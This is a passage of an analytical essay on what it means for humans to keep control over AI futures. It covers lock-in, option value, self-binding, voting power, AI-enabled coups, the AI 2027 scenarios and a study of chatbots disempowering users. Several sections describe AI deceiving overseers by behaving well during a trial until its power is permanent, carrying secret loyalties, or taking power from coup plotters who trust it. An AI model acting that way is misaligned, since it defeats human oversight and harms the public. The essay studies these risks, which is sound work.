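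### How long the ability lasts

Under this definition, a future's place on the chart can depend heavily on the period considered. If the ability to change course has a 0.9 probability of surviving each generation, its probability of surviving twenty generations, or about five hundred years, is 0.9^20, or about 0.12. An even chance of lasting that long would require a probability of about 0.97 per generation. Chart makers who agree about the definition and the facts will therefore place this future near the human end if they consider one generation and near the opposite end if they consider twenty.

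That calculation assumes that people who lose the ability never get it back. If they instead have a 5 percent chance of regaining it in each generation, the probability that they have it after twenty generations is about 0.36, and it never falls below a third. Dictatorships have usually ended, which suggests that the chance of recovery has historically been well above zero. Lock-in matters because it could reduce that chance to almost nothing.

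The risk may also change over time. MacAskill describes *lock-in escape velocity*, in which leaders secure their power for ten years, use that time to secure the next twenty, then the next forty, and so on. If they have a 90 percent chance of getting through each stage, they have about a 35 percent chance of holding power through the first ten stages, which last 10,230 years in total. If their risk of losing power instead starts at 10 percent and halves with each stage, they have about an 81 percent chance of never losing it.

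The last good opportunity to remove such leaders could therefore come long before anyone has built an AGI that can enforce a constitution. People might still have the votes and institutions to remove them in the fifth year, and not realise that it will be much harder in the fifteenth. Stix and colleagues similarly call loss of control a "creeping problem", since the moment it happens may be hard to identify.

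### What it is worth to keep a choice open

Economists have a way to put a value on not committing oneself. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, studied choices between preserving and developing land when development is permanent. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, restates the basic model. Someone decides in each of two periods whether to preserve or develop a piece of land. Nobody knows at first what each choice will be worth in the second period, but they find out just before it begins. The *option value* of not developing yet is

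option value = E[max(*P*, *D*)] − max(E[*P*], E[*D*])

where *P* and *D* are the second-period benefits of preserving and developing, and E means the average over the possible outcomes. The first term is what a person can expect if they decide after learning the facts, and the second is what they can expect if they settle the matter now. The difference is never negative, because a person who has learned the facts can still do what they would have done without them. This holds even for people who don't mind risk.

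The same reasoning applies to giving an AI permanent power. Suppose human government has a value of 0, and the AI has an 80 percent chance of governing well, worth 10, and a 20 percent chance of governing badly, worth −20. The expected value of handing over power is 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20 = 4, so people who had to decide now would hand it over. People who could first find out which kind of AI they had would hand over power only to a good one, for an expected value of 0.8 × 10 = 8. The option to wait is worth the difference, 4. They should wait unless an immediate handover would gain them more than 4 in the meantime.

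Fisher stresses that the option has value only because waiting brings information and the choice is still open when that information arrives. The OECD likewise lists the opportunity to learn as a third condition, alongside uncertainty and irreversibility.

Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, notes that Arrow and Fisher assumed the information would arrive with time whether or not anyone developed the land. That assumption may fail for AI. People might discover how an AI governs only by letting it govern, in which case waiting would teach them little. They would learn more from a trial they could end. People who appoint the dismissible administrator run such a trial, since they see a full term of its government and can still return to their own.

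Even then, people learn something only if a bad AI behaves differently from a good one during the trial. If a bad AI has probability *q* of passing, the option is worth 4(1 − *q*) in this example. It is worth 1 if three in four bad AIs would pass, and nothing if all of them would. A bad AI could pass by behaving well until people made its power permanent.

Option value gives people a reason to want reversibility, but it doesn't settle whether reversibility is a form of control. People who were already certain that the AI was good would have nothing to learn, so they would lose no option value by giving up the ability to stop it, even though they could no longer change how they were governed.

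### Giving up control on purpose

In Tegmark's story, the makers of an AI give up control once they believe it wants humans to flourish. Nobody forces or tricks them. If their belief is correct, they get the world they intended, so the handover looks like an exercise of control. But afterward, neither they nor anyone else can revise it.

John Stuart Mill discussed a similar case in *On Liberty* (1859), where he argued that the law should not enforce a contract by which someone sells himself into slavery. Mill doesn't deny that the sale is a free choice. But he thought the usual reason for letting people make their own choices is respect for their liberty, and that this reason doesn't support a choice to give up all later use of it.

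The makers likewise exercise control by handing it over, and doing so ends their control. On a reversibility axis, their world is near the human end until the handover and at the opposite, low end afterwards. If the chart has only one point for this future, it should be at the low end, because nearly all of the future comes after the handover.

Mill's argument still applies even though a slave works for his master, whereas this AI works for humans. That difference matters a great deal for how well people live, but the argument doesn't depend on the master being cruel, and people are no more able to replace a kind AI than a harsh one.

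A better defence of the handover draws on the philosopher Jon Elster's *Ulysses and the Sirens* (1979), which examines self-binding, or how people can act rationally by restricting their later choices. Ulysses wanted to hear the Sirens, whose song lured sailors to their deaths, so he had his crew tie him to the mast and told them to ignore his pleas. He briefly gave up control of his movements but kept control of his voyage. The AI's makers might similarly fear that they or their successors will become greedy, frightened or cruel, and hand over power to protect the aims they hold after careful thought.

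But Ulysses arranged for his release, and once the danger had passed, his crew untied him and he could give orders again. He also bound only himself. Elster became more cautious about extending the idea to politics, and in *Ulysses Unbound* (2000) he emphasised that people who write constitutions may be trying to bind others. The AI's makers bind everyone alive and everyone born later, most of whom never agreed to it.

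MacAskill's example of a religious zealot takes self-binding further. The zealot uses future technology to make himself permanently certain that his faith is true, so unlike Ulysses, who asked to be untied, he will never ask to be released. If the AI's makers also arranged for later generations to approve of the handover, nobody would want to reverse it.

How to classify a handover therefore depends on its terms. If power returns to people on a fixed date, or when a body that the AI can't influence calls for it, they are like Ulysses and still have a good deal of control. If power never returns, the handover is like the sale Mill described, even if the makers judged the AI correctly.

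### Entrenched rights and unfinished projects

Some irreversible choices seem to express control rather than end it. A country that permanently bans torture, for example, appears to be shaping its future. Germany's constitution, the Basic Law, similarly forbids amendments that would affect certain principles, including human dignity and democracy.

A constitutional ban on certain amendments takes away only a legal right. Later generations still have the means to change course, since people who were determined enough could replace the whole constitution. Germany's Basic Law will lapse, under its own terms, if the German people freely adopt a new constitution. A constitution that an AGI enforced through the army and the police would take away those means as well.

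The content of the rule matters too. A permanent ban on cancelling elections removes one option but protects people's ability to reverse almost everything else. The gatekeeper also removes only one option, although nobody can dismiss the gatekeeper itself. A permanent tax rate or state religion doesn't make other decisions easier to reverse. Neither does a permanent ban on torture, but it protects people from something terrible. A country that adopts this ban gives up a little control for something it reasonably values more, so a good decision can reduce control.

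The opposite worry is that people who can reverse everything may never finish anything. Suppose a forest takes forty years to restore and parliament votes every year on whether to continue. If the project has a 95 percent chance of surviving each vote, it has only a 13 percent chance of surviving all forty. If parliament votes once a decade instead, with the same odds each time, the chance rises to 81 percent. Similarly, a government that can cancel its debts overnight will find it hard to borrow, so being free to change its mind can limit what it can do.

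Defenders of the definition can reply that it requires people to have the *ability* to change course without unbearable losses, not to use it all the time. Long intervals between votes, notice periods and large required majorities can protect a project without making it permanent, but they also protect mistakes. If parliament reviews the forest once a decade and someone discovers in the second year that the trees are poisoning the water, the planting may continue for eight more years.

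Reversibility can't be the whole of control, because a country that could undo any decision within a week, but never carried one out, would get the top score on this axis while achieving none of its aims. In the 1984 scenario, by contrast, the bureaucracy succeeds in preventing superintelligence, but nobody can change its rules, so the scenario belongs at the bottom of this axis, beside the benevolent dictator.

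## Whose control: individuals, groups and humanity

The officials in the 1984 scenario are human, and so are the people they watch. Whether "humans" control that world therefore depends on which humans the word covers. On a control axis, "humans are in control" can mean that

- at least one human controls what happens to society;
- a ruling group does, such as a junta, a board of directors or a bureaucracy;
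- most people do, by acting through a shared procedure such as voting;
- each person controls their own life.

Humans can have control in one of these senses without having it in another. Where voters decide everything by majority, no single human is in control, and the majority may forbid someone to emigrate or change jobs. In a world of self-sufficient hermits, each person controls their own life but nobody controls society.

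### Control at three scales

Chin and colleagues define control as the ability to set and get goals. They apply this definition to individuals, to coordinated groups such as companies and governments, and to humanity.

In three randomised trials, people worked on fractions or reading exercises, some of them with an AI assistant that the experimenters later withdrew without warning. In the fractions task, people who had used the assistant then solved 57 percent of the test problems, compared with 73 percent for people who had never had it. Whether these individuals lost control depends on whether the help will be there when they need it. Chin and colleagues point out that matches have made people better at lighting fires, even though few people today can light one by rubbing sticks together. Losing that skill matters more if somebody else can take the matches away.

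Their example of a group is the payments company Klarna. Its AI assistant handled 2.3 million customer conversations in its first month and resolved routine queries in under two minutes, while human staff had averaged eleven. Klarna cut back on hiring, service got worse, especially in unusual cases, and the company started recruiting again. Klarna had full authority over its customer service throughout, but for a while it lost the ability to give customers the service it wanted.

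For humanity, Chin and colleagues cite an estimate that in late 2025 three companies (Anthropic, OpenAI and Google) supplied 88 percent of the market for language models that businesses build into their own software. The danger is that many organisations fail at once. Suppose a hundred hospitals each rely on an AI that fails one day in a hundred. If every hospital has a different system and the failures are unrelated, the chance that ten or more fail on the same day is about 1 in 13 million. If they all share one system, all hundred fail together one day in a hundred. Each hospital's AI fails equally often in both cases, but when they all fail together, no hospital can send its patients to another.

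Control can also grow at one scale and shrink at another. Voters restrain a government because they can remove it, and it can restrain them by limiting what they may say. If AI makes surveillance and censorship cheaper, the government gains control and voters lose it.

### One vote among eight billion

Even a fair procedure that gives the public complete control gives each member of it very little. Suppose 8 billion people vote yes or no on one question, each choosing at random, and then one more person votes. The last vote changes the result only if the others have split exactly evenly. For a large even number *n* of other voters, the probability of that is

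P(exact tie) ≈ √(2 / (π*n*))

With *n* at 8 billion, the chance of an exact tie is about 1 in 112,000. It is this small because the number of yes votes has a standard deviation of about 45,000, so a tie is only one of many thousands of fairly likely results.

This probability is also the voter's counterfactual influence over the result. Together, the voters have an influence of 1, because the proposal passes if they all support it and fails if they all oppose it. That figure cannot be recovered from their individual influences, which average 1 in 112,000 and add up to about 71,000.

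Real voters don't toss coins, and the probability of a tie depends heavily on that assumption. If each voter had a 51 percent chance of voting yes, an exact tie would be practically impossible. If that chance were instead equally likely to be anywhere from 45 to 55 percent, the probability of a tie would be about 1 in 800 million. The figure of 1 in 112,000 therefore overstates the individual's influence.

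A small share of voters can dominate a vote by acting together. If 8 billion people vote at random and a bloc of 208,000 more always vote the same way, the bloc will win about 99 percent of the time, although it makes up less than 0.003 percent of the electorate. Lionel Penrose described the power of such "resolute" blocs in *The Elementary Statistics of Majority Voting* (1946). A bloc would have to be much larger in an electorate with settled opinions. Even so, equal votes don't guarantee equal control when some voters coordinate and others don't.

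Control over one's own life can also conflict with what everybody wants. Amartya Sen proved this in 1970 and illustrated it with two men and one copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover*. The first man, a prude, most wants nobody to read it, but would rather read it himself than let the second man enjoy it. The second man most wants the prude to read it, but would rather read it himself than have nobody read it.

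Suppose each man decides for himself whether to read the book. The prude would rather nobody read it than read it himself, so he doesn't read it. The second man would rather read it than leave it unread, so he does. But both men would have preferred the prude to read it instead. They could sign a contract to get that result, but enforcing it would mean making the prude read a book he has decided not to read. A society can't always respect everyone's private choices and also reach the outcome everyone prefers.

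### Can humanity have aims?

If control requires setting goals, someone or something has to set them. In *Group Agency* (2011), Christian List and Philip Pettit argue that a group can be an agent in its own right. It needs something that works as its beliefs and goals, and it has to be able to act on them and keep them reasonably consistent. A company or a court can meet these conditions, but a crowd waiting for a bus doesn't.

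Voting alone may not produce consistent views. Suppose a country will appoint an AI administrator if, and only if, the AI would govern well and citizens could dismiss it later. Three equally large groups of voters disagree:

| | Would it govern well? | Could citizens dismiss it? | Appoint it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Group B | Yes | No | No |
| Group C | No | Yes | No |
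| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each group is consistent, but the majority accepts both conditions for appointing the AI and then refuses to appoint it. The AI takes office if officials count the votes on the two conditions, but not if they count the votes on the final question. Both methods follow the majority, so whoever chooses the method decides whether the AI governs.

List and Pettit proved that no voting rule that treats all voters alike and all propositions alike can turn every possible combination of consistent individual opinions into a complete and consistent set of collective ones. To be an agent, a group has to give up one of these requirements, for example by letting its answers on the conditions settle the conclusion. Its aims are then not just the sum of its members' aims.

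Humanity has no general way of choosing between conflicting goals. Chin and colleagues write that humanity has "no defined locus of authority" and no explicit objectives. For example, governments sign climate treaties while also subsidising fossil fuels, and no institution is responsible for making humanity choose between the two.

On some questions, humanity has come close to acting as an agent. Chin and colleagues cite the ozone layer. Scientists found that it was thinning, governments agreed to ban the chemicals responsible, and the layer is gradually recovering. They also mention the United Nations' development goals, although a list of goals is weaker evidence than a successful ban.

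Their idea of an entity that can set goals is looser than List and Pettit's. It includes research communities that have no central point of approval, and it allows humanity's goals to emerge from culture, markets and argument. But outcomes nobody wants emerge in the same way. A traffic jam results from thousands of individual choices, but it isn't the drivers' goal. There would be better reason to say the drivers have a goal if they could notice the jam, agree on a remedy and carry it out.

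By that standard, humanity is an agent on the few questions for which it has built working institutions. "Humanity keeps control" then most plausibly means that people can make and carry out a common decision when they need one. In a future where every government and company does as it likes, many humans may control many things while humanity is still unable to decide anything.

### The enslaved god, 1984 and the libertarian utopia

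Three of the test scenarios change position depending on what "humans" means. In the table, the first three rows concern control over society and the last row concerns private life.

| Who has to be in control | Enslaved god | 1984 | Libertarian utopia |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least one human | Yes, if one person commands the AI | No | No |
| A ruling group of humans | Yes, if a group commands it | Partly | No |
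| Most people, through a shared procedure | Only if they can direct or replace the commanders | No | No |
| Each person, over their own life | Depends on the commanders | No | Largely, for people with enough property |

The enslaved god scenario leaves open who commands the AI. If one person does, humanity has no more say than it would under an AI dictator. If an elected assembly does, most people may have a great deal of say, but only if the assembly remains accountable to voters once it has a machine that can do the work of every soldier, tax collector and journalist. The scenario therefore belongs at the human end of an axis showing whether any humans are in control, but covers almost the whole range of an axis showing how much control humanity has. On the second axis, a chart should either show the scenario as a line or split it into several futures.

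The 1984 scenario has human rulers in a weaker sense. Officials can arrest a researcher, but none of them can change the rule that requires the arrest. The bureaucracy arguably meets List and Pettit's conditions for being an agent, since it has a goal (preventing superintelligence), collects information through surveillance, and acts on what it finds. Humans make up all its parts, but none of them can redirect it, and it has no way to redirect itself. Its subjects control neither the state nor much of their private lives. This future counts as human-controlled only if having human rulers is enough, even when no human can change how society is run.

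In the libertarian utopia, a landowner in a humans-only zone can decide how to live, whom to admit and which machines to ban, but no human or group of humans can challenge the AIs that own most of the world. If the AIs covered their land with reflective panels that cooled the whole planet, the humans would have no vote and could object only if the cooling counted as damage to their property. Humans would not control the climate, however many zones they ran well.

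Individual control is also unequal there. The system protects property, so people who own none get little from it. A tenant in another person's zone must follow the owner's rules, unless the residents have agreed to govern the zone together. This world therefore ranks fairly high on individual control, with a wide gap between owners and tenants, and near the bottom on collective control over the world.

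### When a few people rule through AI

In *AI-enabled coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that advanced AI could let a small group, or even one person, seize power over a country. Until now, a coup has needed soldiers and officials, who could refuse to take part. AI that replaced them would remove that obstacle.

They describe three ways the danger could arise. A head of state or company could openly deploy AI systems that are loyal to that leader rather than to the law. Someone involved in developing AI could give it a secret loyalty, which it might then build into later systems it helps design. A few people could also have exclusive access to AI that is far better than anyone else's at planning, hacking or designing weapons. In each case, the coup succeeds because the AI does what the plotters want.

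Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen and colleagues give a detailed fictional example in *AI 2027* (2025). The story's leading American AI company, OpenBrain, finds signs that its most advanced AI is working against it. An Oversight Committee of company leaders and government officials votes 6–4 to slow down. In this "slowdown" ending, researchers then build a superintelligence that follows the committee's aims.

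Kokotajlo and colleagues write that they tried to depict the most likely path from that point to a future where "humans remain in control". They don't recommend this path. In their summary of AI 2027, they call the same outcome a "Committee Takeover" and say that it gives senior company and government figures "power over the fate of humanity". The committee chooses to use that power fairly well, by releasing the AI to the public and bringing about rapid growth. But in the same summary, Kokotajlo and colleagues warn that new rulers with fully loyal AIs could ignore the law, the public and even their former allies.

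The two descriptions are compatible because they concern different people. If ten committee members voted at random and a proposal needed six votes, each member's vote would decide the outcome about one time in four. That is nearly 28,000 times as often as for a voter in the world election, while people outside the committee would have no vote.

Rodriguez and Cox describe the two endings of the story as human extinction and an irreversible concentration of power. Kokotajlo's team has since published *AI 2040: Plan A*, which depicts what they think should happen instead. In it, the United States and China agree to delay superintelligence until 2040 and use the time to solve alignment, spread power widely and keep the process reversible. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the proposal includes spreading power across more companies and countries. That would make it harder for one group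 to rule everyone, since rivals could restrain each other. But it wouldn't by itself give ordinary people more say, because a person may have no influence over any of those companies or countries.

#### Does rule by a few count as human control?

One reason to count rule by a small group as human control is that the rulers are human and the AI obeys them. A chart that compares human control with AI control can show how widely humans share power on a separate axis. Separating the two is useful because a coup by people using obedient AIs has different causes from a takeover by disobedient AIs. Making AI more obedient helps prevent a takeover but may make a coup easier.

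Human rulers may also be easier to influence than an AI with alien aims. They have families, want approval, quarrel and grow old. They can feel guilty, and some dictators have given up power. This argument is weaker if rulers can use AI to extend their lives or make their own beliefs permanent, but even a small chance of persuading them is better than none.

The case against counting rule by a small group as human control is that it leaves almost everyone without any. If ten people rule a world of 8 billion, only 1 person in 800 million has any control over its direction. The rest can't set goals for society, change its rules or remove its rulers. They have no more say than they would under an AI, though they may live better or worse.

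When a few people have ruled, everyone else has usually kept some influence because the rulers needed them. If AI ends this dependence, the term "human rulers" will describe a much narrower kind of control than it did in the past, even if the number of rulers stays the same.

It is also unclear whether the few would really be in charge. According to a comment on *AI-enabled coups*, people who use AI to seize power have to trust it during the takeover and can't easily use other humans to keep it in check, so they would make it very easy for a misaligned AI to take power for itself. Observers could see a committee giving orders and an AI carrying them out and still not know which would prevail if they disagreed.

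The arguments in favour show that rule by a few differs from rule by AI, and a good classification should record the difference. But they don't show that *humanity* remains in control. On a single axis about humanity's control, the committee's world belongs close to the benevolent dictator's. It can go at the human end only if the axis is explicitly defined by whether any humans rule.

### Control over one's own life

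Someone who can vote, owns property and is free to choose a career may still lack control over their life if their beliefs and decisions come from someone or something else. In their January 2026 study *Who's in Charge?*, Mrinank Sharma, Miles McCain, Raymond Douglas and David Duvenaud looked for signs of this in real chatbot conversations. Sharma and McCain worked at Anthropic, which makes the chatbot they studied.

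They call a person *situationally disempowered* to the extent that the person's beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgments are not true to their own values, or their actions don't fit those values. Their example is someone deciding whether to support a building project that would clear a forest. A chatbot could convince this person that the forest is only scrubland, pressure them into putting economic needs first when they care more about the forest, or draft a public comment for them that doesn't express their view.

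"Situational" means that the definition takes a person's circumstances as given. A prisoner, or a dissident in the 1984 scenario, who understands his position and acts on his own values is not disempowered in this sense, however few choices he has. The definition therefore covers whether people's choices are their own, and someone scoring individual control would have to measure separately how much those choices can achieve.

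The researchers analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations on Claude.ai from 12 to 19 December 2025. One Claude model filtered out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and a more capable one rated the rest. People's real values seldom appear in a transcript, so the researchers mainly measured the *potential* for disempowerment. For example, a user who asks a chatbot to make all their moral judgments creates an opportunity for the chatbot's values to replace their own. The researchers also looked for signs that disempowerment had happened, such as a user regretting a message the chatbot had written.

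| Finding | Share of conversations |
|---|---|
| Severe potential to distort beliefs | 0.076% |
| Severe potential to distort value judgments | 0.01% to 0.1% |
| Severe potential to distort actions | 0.01% to 0.1% |
| Signs that distorted beliefs had taken hold | 0.048% |
| Signs that a user had acted against their own values | 0.018% |

The study found no signs that a user's value judgments had actually become distorted. The rates are low, but a service with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 with severe potential to distort beliefs. About 8 percent of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for some kind of distortion, compared with less than 1 percent of those on software development, which made up about 40 percent of all use.

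In a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential received a higher share of positive ratings than average, as did those in which users had apparently adopted false beliefs. The share was well below average when users had acted against their values, probably because the researchers often identified those cases by the user's regret.

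Disempowerment potential also became more common in the rated conversations between late 2024 and late 2025. It rose even within the personal topics where it was already most common, so a change in topics can't fully explain the increase. But the people who gave ratings may have changed, or users may have become more willing to discuss their troubles. The researchers don't attribute the rise to any one cause.

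The exact rates are uncertain. If the classifier wrongly marked one harmless conversation in 2,000 as severe, those errors alone would produce a rate of 0.05 percent. Over 95 percent of its ratings were within one level of a human's, but this doesn't rule out an error rate that low. On the other hand, the study looked at each conversation in isolation, so it would miss anyone who regretted a decision later and never told the chatbot. It also covered only one company's product, and people may use other chatbots differently.

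Effects too small to matter to individuals can still matter to a group. In the random world election, if an AI that everyone consults raised each person's chance of voting yes from 50 percent to 50.0013 percent, it would change about one vote in 77,000. "Yes" would win about 99 percent of the time. The public would lose most of its control over the result, even though each person would have almost as much control over their own vote as before. Changing the result of an election with a clear favourite would take a much larger effect. Chin and colleagues describe a 2023 experiment on about 5,000 users of the social network X, in which switching on the algorithmic feed changed people's political attitudes. The change persisted after they switched back to a chronological feed.

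#### Seeing and choosing how AI is used

The November 2023 essay from the Imagining the Digital Future Center proposes an axis for individual control that doesn't depend on superintelligence. It asks whether citizens can see the role AI plays in their daily lives and, ideally, make choices about its use. A second axis asks whether AI can recognise and refuse orders that would break the law or violate human rights. Together, they give four scenarios for 2040:

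| | AI can refuse such orders | AI can't refuse them |
|---|---|---|
| Citizens can see and choose | Careful Choices | AI as Infrastructure |
| Citizens mostly can't | Angel on the King's Shoulder | And Then It Got Worse |

The essay describes Careful Choices as the healthiest of the four, and And Then It Got Worse as close to real conditions in the 2020s. Researchers can check parts of the first axis today, which is one of its attractions. For example, they can find out whether a bank tells applicants that an AI assessed their loan, and whether applicants can ask for a human instead.

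However, people may be able to see AI's role but not choose for themselves, or vice versa. Under the benevolent dictator, everyone knows that an AI runs society, but nobody can opt out of its rules. People living under the protector god choose freely in most of daily life but can't see what the AI does. Giving each world a single score would hide these opposite problems, so a chart maker should score the two abilities separately. A person's own choices also have limited effect when other people's choices matter more. For example, a worker who refuses to use AI at home may still have an employer, a landlord and a court that rely on it.

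The essay's second axis is relevant to rule by a few. AI that can refuse unlawful orders gives its owners less control over it, but it may leave everyone else with more control over society, because a would-be dictator could no longer count on its obedience. The essay's idea comes from the American military, which teaches its members to recognise and refuse illegal orders. But such an AI has to judge which orders are unlawful, and if it judges wrongly, the public needs a way to overrule it that a dictator couldn't use.

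## Control compared with what: baselines and cut-off points

Two people who agree that control means effective steering, and that humanity has to do the steering, can still put the same future at opposite ends of the axis. They also need to agree on a baseline, which is the situation they compare the future with, and on which decisions count. If they want to say that humans have "lost" control, they need a cut-off, the level of control below which they call it lost.

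### Three baselines

A chart maker can compare the human influence in a future with the influence people have today, with the influence they could have had, or with the influence AI has.

Suppose, for simplicity, that influence is the amount of resources someone can direct. Today people direct 100 units and AIs direct none. A century later the economy is ten times as large, and people direct 200 units while AIs with aims of their own direct the other 800. If governments had agreed in time to limit what AIs may own, people would have directed 500.

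| Baseline | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|
| What people have today | 200 against 100 | Human influence has doubled |
| What people could have had | 200 against 500 | People have 40% of what was possible |
| What AI has | 200 against 800 | The human share has fallen from 100% to 20% |

All three results are correct, and which one matters depends on what people want to do. If building a hospital costs the same however rich the AIs are, people can build twice as many as before. But the amount of coastline is fixed, and AIs with four times as much to spend can outbid people for it. Majority decisions work the same way. A founder who once owned all of a small company and now owns a fifth of one ten times the size is twice as rich, but the other shareholders can outvote her.

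Kulveit and colleagues draw a related distinction. In *relative* disempowerment, people stay wealthy while their share of influence falls, as in the example above. In *absolute* disempowerment, they struggle to meet basic needs. That would happen here if people directed only 20 units but needed 30 for food and housing, even if the economy were larger than ever. Relative disempowerment could become absolute if AIs bid up the price of land and energy until 200 units bought less food than 100 once did.

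In prosperous gradual disempowerment, people lose the ability to command resources, which is a greater loss than a falling share, but nobody goes hungry. A chart that used basic needs as the baseline would show no loss.

Today's level of human influence is an imperfect baseline because it may be unusually high. In the Hear This Idea interview *Guive Assadi on Whether Humanity Will Choose Its Future*, Assadi describes what the economist Robin Hanson calls the "dreamtime", a period in which the economy grows much faster than the population. People then live far above subsistence, so they can make choices that would otherwise put them at a competitive disadvantage, such as having few children. If the dreamtime ends, human influence could fall below today's level without AI causing the decline.

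How much influence people could have had depends on which alternative the chart maker imagines. The figure of 500 is based on governments signing a treaty. If they would never have signed one, the real alternative may have been 200, in which case people had all the influence they could have had.

Comparing human control with AI control requires a rule for how to count AIs that follow human instructions. If the AIs that direct 800 units are carrying out their owners' instructions, one could credit all 800 to humans. Influence also doesn't always divide into shares of a fixed total. In the earlier example of an AI that shapes public opinion, the public had an influence of 0.8 over school policy and the AI had 0.72, which add up to more than 1. People can also lose control without AI gaining any, as when fake evidence overwhelms a court, so a small AI share doesn't guarantee a large human one.

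### Was humanity ever in control?

Using today's influence as a baseline assumes that people have some influence over the future to lose. *The Ride of Our Lives* (2022), an essay on sustainability, denies this for the decisions that have mattered most, and compares humanity to children on an amusement park ride whose steering wheel does nothing. *A thought on how we describe existential risks from misaligned AI*, a forum post, makes the same objection to people who worry about humanity "losing control of its future". Nobody decided that farming would replace hunting and gathering, that states would grow more complex, or that slavery would become common.

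Farming is the standard example, and Assadi's *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?* explains how it could have spread without anyone choosing it. Farmers got more food from the same land than hunter-gatherers, so their populations grew and they tended to win fights over territory. Hunter-gatherers had to move, die or take up farming. Early farmers were more malnourished and diseased than the people they displaced. Jared Diamond called the change the worst mistake in human history, but Assadi replies that it wasn't a mistake, because no one chose it.

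Assadi calls a future *evolutionary* if competition pushes the world in a direction that almost no one would have chosen. Only the preferences people had before the change count. People living in the resulting world will probably find it reasonable, because many arrangements work better when those involved have come to like them. Whether the outcome is good is a separate question from whether people chose it. If farming had turned out better for everyone, people would have got what they wanted without choosing it, much like the subjects of a benevolent dictator.

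In *Are We Losing Control?*, the engineer Edward A. Lee concludes, "We never had control, and we can't lose what we don't have." He argues that technology evolves and that engineers only supply the mutations. He borrows an example from the French philosopher Alain, who wrote that the sea shaped the fishing boats of Brittany, because builders copied the boats that came back. By the same reasoning, Lee suggests, teenagers may have done more than software engineers to shape Facebook.

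Hanson's essay *No One Rules The World* emphasises how hard it is to coordinate. People act locally for local ends, and the combined result can be one that most of them dislike. His more recent argument about "cultural drift" almost reverses the worry about competition, because the problem is too little competition between cultures. *Trying to understand Hanson's Cultural Drift argument* summarises his view that rivalry between cultures used to matter more than change within them, but that there are now far fewer cultures, and famine and war put less pressure on those that remain. On this view, cultures can now change in harmful ways without rivals replacing them. If Assadi and Hanson are both right, people could escape competition and still not be in control.

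#### The reply that some control differs from none

Lee's conclusion follows only if control is all or nothing, and his own advice suggests that it isn't. He recommends nudging technology with incentives, penalties and public education, because gentle nudges can redirect even a supertanker. Suppose a campaign raises the chance of a good outcome from 40 to 50 percent. The campaigners then have a counterfactual influence of 0.1, which they would lose if no campaign could change anything.

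An evolutionary process doesn't rule out control either. Dog breeders decide which dogs have puppies, even though they don't design the dogs. Assadi similarly allows that competition can be part of a chosen future if somebody set it up for a purpose, as when a government lets companies compete for customers under rules it has written.

Some past choices did last. Assadi mentions political constitutions and features of world religions, along with practices that seem to put countries at a disadvantage, such as restricting nuclear power more heavily than fossil fuels. The forum post grants that some groups, such as the early Christians, had a fairly lasting influence.

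People who lack control over the very long run may have a lot or a little control over other things. Chin and colleagues argue that control exists at different levels, and that people can lose it at a less important level while keeping it at a higher one. It also seems possible to lack control at a higher level while having it at a lower one. Early farmers, for example, had no say in whether farming would cover the world, but they could decide when to sow. The forum post gives the example of *The Matrix*, a film in which machines keep people in a simulated world. Those people may have no less control over the long-run future than hunter-gatherers had twenty thousand years ago, but they have much less control over their own lives.

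I find this reply convincing, but it doesn't establish how much influence people have now. If their influence over the next thousand years is only 0.02, losing all of it would lower the score by 0.02. Someone who thinks the loss would be a catastrophe must either believe the figure is higher or be using a different baseline.

Several people who replied to the forum post chose a different baseline. One suggested that AI could make humanity lose its *potential* to control its future, which humanity could have even if it has never used it. Another went further, arguing that AI will take control one way or another, so shaping that transition is humanity's first and last chance to decide anything about the long run. On this view, humanity can suffer an enormous loss even if it has never controlled its future.

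Assadi thinks the potential may be real, because AGI could allow the kind of lock-in described earlier. But he thinks competition will decide the future unless there is a world government, strong coordination among many powers, or such an advantage for defence that groups can ignore their rivals. The probability of an evolutionary future is then at least

P(no world government) × P(no strong coordination) × P(no strong defensive advantage)

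where each later probability assumes that the earlier conditions have failed. With illustrative values of 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6, the result is about 0.34. Assadi adds that the overall figure should be lower if humans might die out or lose power to AI first. A 20 percent chance of that would bring it down to about 0.27. He doesn't endorse any particular numbers. His point is that a person has to be very confident that at least one of the three conditions will hold before dismissing this kind of future. Even then, humanity would need to know far more than it does about the long-run effects of its choices.

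Potential control is therefore an uncertain baseline, and people can fail to achieve it even if no AI disobeys them. The forum post compares a missed chance to coordinate over AI with the failure of the Baruch Plan, a 1946 American proposal for international control of nuclear technology. The plan failed much more for political reasons than for engineering ones.

It also matters who uses the potential. In Assadi's view, humanity chooses its future even if only one group of people ever sets the AGIs' goals. By the standard of collective control, only that group chooses, and everyone born later has less freedom to choose than people have now.

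### Range and cut-off: the gatekeeper

People in the gatekeeper's world can abolish money, start a war or settle Mars, but the AI stops them from building another superintelligence. Because that is the AI's only restriction, the case is a good test of how someone classifying AI futures handles exceptions.

The simplest method is to count decisions. If humans face ten major decisions and can make nine of them, they score 0.9. But the score depends on how the chart maker divides up the decisions, even when nothing in the world changes. If the list has 999 ordinary laws and the one forbidden project, building a superintelligence, the score is 0.999. If that project is split into ten, such as a superintelligence for medicine, another for defence and another for physics, and listed beside the other nine decisions, the score is 9/19, or about 0.47.

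Weighting decisions by importance removes this problem, because dividing a decision also divides its weight. If the decision whether to build another superintelligence has weight *w* out of a total of 1, humans score 1 − *w*. Choosing *w* is difficult because it requires a forecast of what a second superintelligence would do. Suppose only a second superintelligence could discover how to stop people ageing. By preventing one from being built, the gatekeeper would also prevent humans from deciding whether to stop ageing, although it is indifferent to how long people live. *w* would therefore have to include the weight of every decision that depends on the forbidden one.

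Under a stricter rule, people are not in control if even one decision is closed to them. That would mean nobody has ever been in control, since people can't choose to travel faster than light. Limiting the rule to attainable goals avoids this problem, but the rule is still too strict. A country whose neighbours would defeat any invasion it launched can't choose to conquer them, yet few people would say it doesn't govern itself.

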